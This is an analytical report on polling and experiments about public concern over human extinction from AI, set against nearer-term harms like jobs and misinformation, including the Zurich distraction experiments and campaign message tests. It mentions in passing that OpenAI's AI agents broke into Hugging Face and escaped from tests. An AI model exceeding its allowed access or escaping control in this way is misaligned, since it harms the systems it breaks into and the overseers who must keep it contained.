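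Liberals have also become much more concerned, even though the national total has been stable. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by about September 2026. If liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, their rise alone would add almost 5 points to the national figure. Some or all of that rise may have happened before the staff warnings.

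In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden voters. But in Politico's poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

The partisan gap predates Trump calling the danger a hoax, so his remark did not create it. In a survey of 2,177 adult citizens from 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Liberals may distrust AI because they associate AI companies with Trump's administration, though these polls did not test that. But in Politico's poll, 17% on each side gave the most alarmed answer.

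### A lasting change or a reaction to the news?

There is some reason to expect the fear of September 2026 to fade. YouGov took its first reading in April 2023, within two weeks of the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. Although nobody had made AI safe by the end of 2024, the share who were concerned had fallen by 10 percentage points.

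In September 2026, Quinnipiac also found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, almost the same as in March. Three weeks of warnings had apparently not changed these expectations. But people could easily become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer, because the question was about daily life.

But concern had already recovered by April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned, so that burst of news cannot explain the recovery. YouGov's September poll for The Economist also found concerns about AI in general rising quickly. The warnings most likely added to concern that close to half the population already shared. Pollsters would need to ask the same questions again, in months when extinction isn't in the headlines, to show how much of the increase lasts.

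### Britain

British polls are less regular, but their results also depend on wording. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. This is close to Quinnipiac's 73% and far above the 45% of Americans who were concerned about the end of the human race, but it does not necessarily mean that Britons are more frightened. "Could pose a threat" and "could potentially threaten" are both mild phrases, and a person can agree that nuclear weapons threaten humanity without expecting them to end it.

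An earlier British survey by YouGov came closer to measuring what is on people's minds by asking what they thought of first when AI came up. It took place during the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, when warnings of extinction were all over the news. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought of everyday life, such as jobs and society.

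YouGov surveyed Britain again after the staff warnings of September 2026. It titled its report *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and "impact" includes much more than extinction.

### How the wording moves the answer

People who are concerned about human extinction from AI may think it is probable, or improbable but horrifying. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned. So we would expect fewer people to call extinction likely than to be concerned about it.

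In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and a similar share, 46%, were concerned about it. In 2026 the gap between these two measures was large. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This is the lowest of the recent American figures, and about half the 53% who had said eight months earlier that AI was likely to "destroy humanity". Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but probably not enough to explain the drop. Perhaps some people take "destroy humanity" to mean ruining the way we live, a reading that "go extinct" doesn't allow.

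Many people also evidently use "somewhat likely" for something that could happen. In the 2023 survey, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction. A quarter thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, and 62% of an act of God. The last two figures add up to 132%, so at least 32% of people must have called both likely. Unless respondents regard a nuclear war as an act of God, the two can't each have a better than even chance of ending humanity, because it can only end once.

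In early 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race (14% very and 26% somewhat, which don't add up to 41% because of rounding). Another 26% were not very concerned and 19% were not at all concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race. The 4-point difference may be chance, but the first figure should be clearly higher, because "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. People probably react to the danger the pollster names, and think of fewer dangers when the pollster names none.

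People with no firm opinion tend to choose the middle of a scale, and Politico's poll counted the middle answer, "moderate", towards the majority. If Public First had not offered "moderate" and those respondents had split evenly between the answers above and below it, the headline figure would have been 50%.

YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer in April 2026, and 18% chose it. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 2% gave no opinion. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 54% of YouGov's and 74% of Quinnipiac's were concerned. Leaving out the unsure narrows the gap between the polls from 28 points to 20, so the "not sure" option may account for more than a quarter of it. The rest must come mainly from the wording, the timing and how each pollster finds its respondents.

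The same person could call human extinction from AI very unlikely or fairly likely, depending on the period in question. A 0.5% chance each year, for example, adds up to about 5% over 10 years, 22% over 50 years and 39% over a century. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) therefore asked separately about the next 10 years and the next 50 in its poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023. YouGov's long-running question sets no time limit, and Politico asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, so neither can be compared with Hubinger's estimate, which covers one decade.

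Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, out of politeness or haste. This agreement bias could have affected a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 American adults from 9 to 15 May 2023. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* reports that 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided. This is evidently the survey that the Center for AI Safety cited when it released its Statement on AI Risk. Business Insider described the threat as an "existential threat to humanity", which is a stronger claim.

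Some people agree with any statement put to them, but there would have to be many of them to overturn a result like this. If 10 of the 61 in every hundred who agreed would have agreed with anything, then 51 of the other 90, or 57%, agreed because they meant it. A pollster can avoid the problem by offering two opposite answers. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a question for Britons from 10 September, offers "realistic" and "unrealistic".

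### How much a worried answer means

Even the lowest of these figures, 27%, is too high to be explained by careless respondents, and it means that tens of millions of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction. Some people who know the technology well share this fear. In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. Frequent users may also differ from others in age and education, so using AI isn't necessarily what worries them.

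But the answers are poor evidence of what people expect to happen to themselves. In the April 2026 survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but only 28% thought it would affect their own lives negatively, and only 19% thought it would affect their lives a lot. Anyone who expects AI to kill them should have given both of the last two answers. Many of the 45% must therefore either see extinction as a remote possibility or expect it to happen after their lifetimes.

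The belief also has little influence on what voters care about most. In the poll that Jain reports, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI. Voters could name only two issues, so Jain's headline is too harsh in saying that those who thought extinction likely but did not name AI "don't care". Even so, most of the voters who named AI did so for some reason other than thinking extinction likely.

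## Which AI harms come first when people have to choose?

Americans give existential risk from AI less weight the more a question makes them choose between concerns, and there is little sign that this has changed since 2023. When they rate aims for AI policy one at a time, they consider keeping AI under human control about as important as protecting workers. When they have to choose, they worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and they think nuclear war is much more likely than AI to end humanity. Almost nobody mentions AI when pollsters ask an open question about the country's problems.

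### Rating harms on one scale

In a rating question, people judge each item separately on the same scale. This lets a pollster compare harms, but people can still rate all of them very important.

Researchers used this method on AI well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Each respondent rated a random selection from a list of 13 governance challenges on how likely each was to affect people within ten years and how important it was to manage. The top four were surveillance, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks and data privacy. The list did not include extinction. Two items, aligning AI with human values and critical failures of AI systems, were fairly close to loss of control, but neither reached the top four.

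Human control did much better in a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

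This is the best evidence that the public gives loss of control the same weight as a nearer-term harm. NORC drew its sample at random rather than from volunteers, and respondents did not call everything important, since the last item got less than half. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on the top two aims, though they differed on the economy, China and the environment. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried the same story, but its headline mentioned human control and not workers, so anyone who read only the headline would have missed that the two tied.

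However, "human control" is a mild phrase, and few people would call it unimportant. A person may want it because AI could kill everyone, or because a hospital should have a doctor check what its software recommends. The result shows wide support for keeping people in charge, which would reduce existential risk, but it does not show that eight in ten Americans are thinking about extinction.

People are much less concerned about extinction than about other harms when the question names it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early 2026, found that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. These questions covered all technology,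 but extinction also ranked below each of the ten other harms in YouGov's *AI* (2026), the April survey about AI.

These ratings evidently depend more on how likely a harm seems than on how bad it would be. That is understandable, since people can see deepfakes on their phones but can only guess at the probability of extinction.

Most polls from autumn 2026 that compared harms did not mention extinction. In September, CBS News found that even more Americans worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own, and that they also worried about jobs. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 73% of them saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems and 65% feared significant job losses.

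Someone who fears hacking may be thinking of criminals or of AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's tests, so some of the 73% could be worried about losing control of AI.

### Worry for oneself and worry for society

Most people seem to worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves, so fear of personal harm may not be why nearer-term harms rate highly. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study of 16 concerns about AI for the website Clearer Thinking, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about effects on society, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the other concerns, which clustered closely together.

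Polls on jobs have a similar gap. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority expected the same. Yet Saad (2026), in the Gallup report *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, though this was up 7 points from a year earlier.

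So people rate some nearer-term harms highly without expecting to be the victims. Familiarity probably matters more than personal risk. Nearly everyone has seen a false story online or heard of someone who lost a job, and can easily picture more of the same. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate all day. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but said he had no way to control where AI was going.

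### People with AI or AI by itself

When Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

Misuse comes ahead of loss of control by 19 points, 52% to 33%. But the question doesn't compare nearer-term harms with existential risk, because either answer could include both. Misuse would include a terrorist using AI to design a virus that killed everyone, as well as a government using AI to repress its citizens. Loss of control might include an AI agent bringing down a power grid for a day.

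Many of the people who chose misuse must also be worried about human survival. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. Even if that group included all of the 33% who chose autonomous agents and the 14% who chose neither or gave no opinion, at least 26% of Americans would be concerned about human survival but more concerned about humans misusing AI.

A third of the public is also a large share for an outcome that has not yet happened. But the question offered only two options, and fewer people would almost certainly have chosen autonomous AI if the list had also included scams, job loss, false information and privacy.

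### How 73 worried people can give four first choices

Suppose 100 people rate three AI harms from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counts as concern. Of these people, 38 are very concerned about human survival, 35 are somewhat concerned, and 27 are not concerned or not sure. Those group sizes match Quinnipiac's result, but the other numbers are invented.

| People | Extinction | False information | Job loss | Ranked first |
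|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 | Extinction |
| 34 | 8 | 9 | 7 | False information |
| 35 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Job loss |
| 27 | 1 | 6 | 4 | False information |

When a pollster asks about each harm separately, 73 people say they are concerned about extinction and 73 about job loss. If the pollster then asks which of the three harms is worst, 61 choose false information, 35 choose job loss and only 4 choose extinction, even though nobody has changed their mind. The 34 people in the second row are very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about something else, and asking for the worst harm records only their greatest worry.

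Rankings can also change a lot when opinions change only slightly. If the 34 people in the second row raised their rating for extinction from 8 to 10, the number who ranked it first would go from 4 to 38, while the number who were concerned would stay at 73. A campaign that made worried people more worried would then have a large effect on a poll that asks people to rank harms, but no effect on one that asks whether they are concerned.

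The result also depends on which items are on the list. If the pollster dropped false information, the same 34 people would choose extinction over job loss, again giving it 38 first choices, even though their ratings hadn't changed. A pollster could make extinction look unimportant by adding a few popular harms to the list, or make it look more important by splitting false information into deepfakes, bots and biased search results, so that the people who would have chosen it were divided among three items.

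### AI against nuclear war and other threats

Other pollsters compare AI with other threats to humanity's survival, not with other AI harms. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, where American adults could name just one most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The gap was much smaller in YouGov's survey that month, where people rated each cause separately and nearly two-thirds as many cited AI as cited nuclear weapons.

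More recent polls allow more than one choice. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov let 1,128 American adult citizens name up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 9% to 16% of people in each country surveyed put robots or AI among their three, compared with 53% to 65% for nuclear war.

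The rise from 4% to at least 9% doesn't show that AI has gained on nuclear war, because people could name only one risk in 2023 and could name three in the later question. Someone who names nuclear war, climate change and AI when given three choices might have named only nuclear war in 2023. Extra choices add more to the share for options that many people rank second or third than to the share for the favourite, which many people already chose when they had only one choice.

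The causes on these lists may also overlap. AI could help someone make a pandemic virus or lead a government to launch nuclear missiles by mistake. A respondent who fears this could reasonably choose "a pandemic" or "nuclear war", and the pollster would not count that answer as fear of AI.

Even so, the gap is too wide for overlap alone to explain. People rank AI far below nuclear war as a cause of extinction, and they have a decent reason. Thousands of nuclear warheads exist and nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities, whereas no AI capable of ending humanity exists yet. But asking people for the most likely cause doesn't measure which danger they think most needs attention. Governments have had nuclear treaties, inspectors and hotlines for decades, so someone could think nuclear war is more likely and still want additional diplomatic effort to go to AI.

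### Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk

Pollsters have used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement as a survey question. In one 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The 70% of voters who want AI treated as a priority alongside nuclear war are compatible with the 4% who name it ahead of nuclear war, because agreeing with the Statement only means adding AI to a list of priorities, without removing anything or saying which comes first. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times more likely than an AI catastrophe can honestly agree. The question also leaves out trade-offs, such as higher taxes or slower medical research.

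It is therefore closer to a stand-alone question than to a comparison, and its result is similar to those of the milder stand-alone questions. It provides very little evidence of how people rank the risk. It is more useful as evidence of what voters would accept, because it suggests that most would not find it absurd for a government to put AI extinction on its agenda.

Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the Statement to explain why. Some thought other problems were more important, and others did not believe AI would cause extinction. An incident in which an AI killed many people might persuade someone who thinks the danger is science fiction, but it would be less likely to persuade someone who accepts the danger and thinks climate change is more urgent.

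### The country's most important problem

Gallup measures the salience of issues by regularly asking Americans, in an open question, to name the most important problem facing the country today. It then sorts their answers into categories.

Gallup's latest detailed results, *Consumption Habits* (2026), have no separate category for AI. They are based on telephone interviews with 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", rounds to 0%, which means fewer than six people mentioned it. It reached 1% in April and rounded to 0% in every other month of the year up to July. In July, 28% mentioned the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living.

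By this measure, the public gives almost no weight to existential risk from AI or to most of its nearer-term harms. Only 1% mentioned unemployment or jobs, and some of them probably weren't thinking about AI. Few people mentioned other possible causes of extinction either. About 2% named war in general, 1% named climate change or other environmental problems, and disease rounded to 0%, only six years after a pandemic began. Even Americans who consider nuclear war the most likely cause of human extinction don't usually name it when asked about the country's problems, so not mentioning AI doesn't necessarily mean that people think it is harmless.

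The categories may also hide some concern about AI. If a person says "jobs" because AI has replaced their coworkers, the answer counts as unemployment. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), a January survey of 2,010 Australian adults, shows a similar pattern. Digital privacy was very or moderately important to 87%, the future of employment to 83% and misinformation to 80%, but AI to only 68%. People apparently care more about the things AI might damage than about AI itself. Talking about jobs and privacy would help a politician reach some voters who would ignore a speech about AI.

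Somewhat more people pick AI when pollsters ask for more than one issue. In the poll that Jain reports, 6% of voters put it among their top two.

Gallup's July interviews took place before Jacob Coxon resigned and before the warnings of September. The closest later evidence is *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), which Gallup published on 29 October. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, and AI was not in the top three despite weeks of headlines about extinction. AI did enter the campaign through data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders note had taken a prominent role in major political races. Data centres are local projects that voters can ask a candidate to stop, and 66% of Americans in the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos opposed building new ones.

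### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

The comparisons published since 2023 mostly use different items, scales and numbers of choices, so they do not form a trend. The 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe had no item resembling the broad phrase "human control", and its items on alignment and system failure were more technical. If the Associated Press and NORC had asked their question in 2023, human control might have tied with protecting workers then too.

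The available trends give little support to the idea that concern about existential risk is catching up with concern about nearer-term harms. Concern about AI ending the human race was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, so the gap would have narrowed only if worry about nearer-term harms had fallen, and worry about jobs, at least, has lately been rising. One fear can grow without reducing another, and experiments from the University of Zurich also address this.

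Liberals may be an exception. YouGov found that they have become much more concerned about AI ending humanity, so their concern about extinction has probably grown relative to some other harms. But their concern about privacy, misinformation and job loss could have grown just as much.

The warnings of September 2026 may also have changed how the public as a whole ranks these concerns. The tie between human control and protecting workers dates from the end of that month, when control was in the news almost every day.

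## What happens when people are shown warnings of extinction?

Three experiments in 2024 found that people who read warnings of extinction from AI came to think it slightly more possible and mostly rated AI's present harms as highly as before, though one experiment found a hint of the opposite. Campaigners have since tested whether warnings about AI make people want to act, and warnings of extinction came last.

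### The case that extinction is a distraction

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Many critics took this view in 2023, soon after the Statement on AI Risk. A *Nature* editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates risk, quotes this line to dispute it.

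*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses critics' statements in the press to reconstruct the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. According to this argument, the warnings increase hype and investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, help companies steer public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Together, these effects would leave less effort for addressing the harm AI is already doing.

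The critics placed the blame differently. Nature's editors thought doomsday stories encouraged countries to race each other, which benefits AI companies and weakens calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use the subject to look responsible, and that politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with existing problems. *AI and the falling sky* pointed to the conflict of interest when technology leaders run the public debate about ethics. It also counted existential risks unrelated to AI among the neglected subjects, so AI's present harms aren't the only subject competing with its future risks for attention.

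Warnings of extinction could draw attention away from nearer-term harms even if everyone who gives them is sincere. Most public problems compete for attention on similar terms, but extinction can outweigh all of them at once. A legislator who had ten days of hearings to allocate and fully accepted Bostrom's arithmetic about future lives would never have a reason to spend one on biased hiring software.

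Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the effects they examined. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the fear. More investment could also fund work on present harms, and people other than executives signed the Statement too. Uuk, a member of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the team was not neutral, but its point about ChatGPT is a good one.

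The rival view is that worries about AI reinforce one another. Someone who reads that a company may lose control of its AI might also trust that company less with private data. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compare this with environmental politics, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy supply eventually merged into one cause. They add that some remedies serve several purposes. If lawmakers responded to suicides linked to chatbots by requiring safety tests and independent audits, the same inspectors could later examine models for more dangerous abilities. They don't think this would happen automatically, because lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

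The two views predict opposite effects on individual opinion. Reading about extinction should make people care less about present harms if it distracts them, and more if worries reinforce one another.

### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question, with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. All came from the online panel Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

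Each experiment had four groups. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening lines of its article. Another saw five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

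Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome, a measure they call "capability". They later realised that this question might mix up how likely people think a harm is with how bad they think it would be. So in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In June they asked all three questions.

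In June, participants rated existential risks clearly below immediate ones on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen. The control group, which had read no warnings, ranked them in the same order. Participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact.

Oddly, people rated a threat to humanity's existence as no more significant than biased software or lost jobs. Part of the reason may be that the scale stopped at 10, so someone who had given job losses a 9 had only one point left to show that extinction would be worse.

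The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
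| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
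| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at the 0.05 level, three or four would appear to succeed by luck alone, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

The warnings made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. Ratings rose by about 6% or 7% of the width of the five-point scale, and the effect was weaker still on the ten-point scale. A larger change from reading only five headlines would have been surprising.

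Six of the table's seven ratings of immediate harms went up, but only one increase, in February, remained statistically significant after the adjustment. These results aren't enough to show that worries reinforce one another, though they fit that view better than the distraction hypothesis.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the conventional threshold, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. The fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. A calculation from the unadjusted P-values for June indicates that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point questions about immediate harms would be hard to reconcile with the data.

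Half of the participants in the May experiment were British, while everyone in the June experiment was American. In May each person also rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while in June they rated all of them. A real effect could therefore be confined to Britain or to particular harms, but it would be modest, since 0.42 points is less than 5% of the scale.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction from present risks, which is a fair summary and a little weaker than their paper's title. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

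### Where attention really is scarce

Survey respondents can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers, research funders and parliaments have limited space, money and time, and many of the critics were worried about competition for these. If an editor has room for one AI story, a warning of extinction may push out an investigation of biased hiring software. Readers would then hear less about the bias, even if the warning did not change their opinion of it. The experiments could not detect this effect because reading about extinction did not stop participants from reading something else.

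The main questions also measured beliefs about harms rather than attention to them. A person can still think deepfakes are a serious problem but no longer read about them or expect a politician to act.

To measure the wider effects, researchers would need to know what institutions would have done without the warnings. Axios reported that after the alarm of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The senators might otherwise have spent that time on AI and jobs. But if they would have spent it on something unrelated to AI, the briefing took no attention away from nearer-term harms. The best-known early example, President Biden's executive order on AI, doesn't look like a case of warnings displacing those harms. It came five months after the Statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as weapons.

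Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had argued that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, has publicly withdrawn that argument. He thought the distraction had not happened in policy either, because campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms had often benefited from each other's work. This is one well-placed observer's impression, not a measurement, but he had no obvious reason to want his earlier argument to be wrong.

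The experiments also covered only a few minutes of exposure. Someone who answers questions right after reading five headlines may respond differently from someone who has heard about extinction every week for three years. The effect could fade by the next day, or build up over time. Repeated warnings might also make people so tired of AI that they ignore every harm it does, which a single session would not detect.

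The Zurich experiments also date from 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, when few people outside the field had thought much about extinction from AI. New headlines might have less effect on people who already know the warnings, or more on those who now find them believable. Present harms have changed too. According to Axios, Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before the extinction debate reached them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiments since these events, although the data and code are public.

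Two smaller studies also point to modest effects from short texts. In one, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read safety material and moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the other, a pilot by Wilson, who advocates spreading such material, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52% then said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This apparent effect, far bigger than the one in Zurich, may be overstated because participants judged their own change of mind, and people who have just read an argument may well give the answer its author seems to want.

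### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners need people to act on their concern. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

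Respondents compared the 18 messages through a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message's score rises when people choose it as the most compelling and falls when they choose it as the least.

Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and the theme was the worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth out of six. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children did nearly as well and more consistently. Messages about weapons had modest scores.

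MaxDiff scores are relative, so one of the 18 messages would score lowest even if all of them were persuasive. Suppose the best message would lead 40% of people to sign a petition and the worst would lead 35%. The worst would still lose most of its comparisons and look like a failure. The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing, or neither.

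Three messages are also few for a theme as large as existential risk. In the mental health theme, one badly received message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, lowered the average score, which would otherwise have been zero, the middle of the scale. The theme generally mattered more than the wording, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, but a better writer might still have written a message about extinction that people liked.

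People also sometimes misjudge what would make them act. In the same project's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that scored highest in the message test might produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

The team has a stake in the subject, since Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe that extinction is a real danger, so they probably didn't want this result, which makes it more credible. But the result also supports the strategy they recommend, which is to win people over by talking about everyday harms and then push for rules that cover catastrophic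 ones too.

Extinction also came last in a British trial, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

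This trial was randomised, and it didn't depend entirely on what people said they would do, since more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index shows the order of the harms better than the size of the differences between them, because a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted. Social Change Lab also has a practical purpose. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

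Messages about jobs worked best in the United States test, but in the British one they came far behind messages about the environment. The results on extinction were similar even though the tests used different methods, so poor wording in one of them is less likely to explain the finding.

The same post compares two real campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In Pennsylvania, a petition against one proposed data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching in London, and residents of a small town can stop a local building project. Some people who stayed at home may have feared extinction as much as the marchers did but thought a march would achieve nothing.

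### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers, each of which has support from research on other subjects.

People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, sometimes by playing down or rejecting the message. A slogan warning that everyone will die could therefore catch people's attention and then lose it.

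People also underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubles every six months, it is four times as large after one year and 1,024 times as large after five. Someone who expects every year to add the same amount as the first would predict only a 16-fold increase after five years. To that person, a scenario in which AI goes from writing emails to overpowering governments within a few years sounds absurd.

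Finally, people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Consistent with this, worldwide internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit, but rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

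Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these barriers applies to AI. The message test shows that existential risk scored badly, but it doesn't show why.

Other results weaken the case for two of the barriers. If thoughts of death put people off, they should avoid the subject of nuclear war too, yet Americans name it far more readily than AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Avoiding thoughts of death might still explain why frightened people do nothing, but it can't explain why AI ranks so far below nuclear war. Exponential growth bias should likewise make forecasts of mass unemployment from AI as hard to believe as warnings of extinction, yet jobs were the most successful theme.

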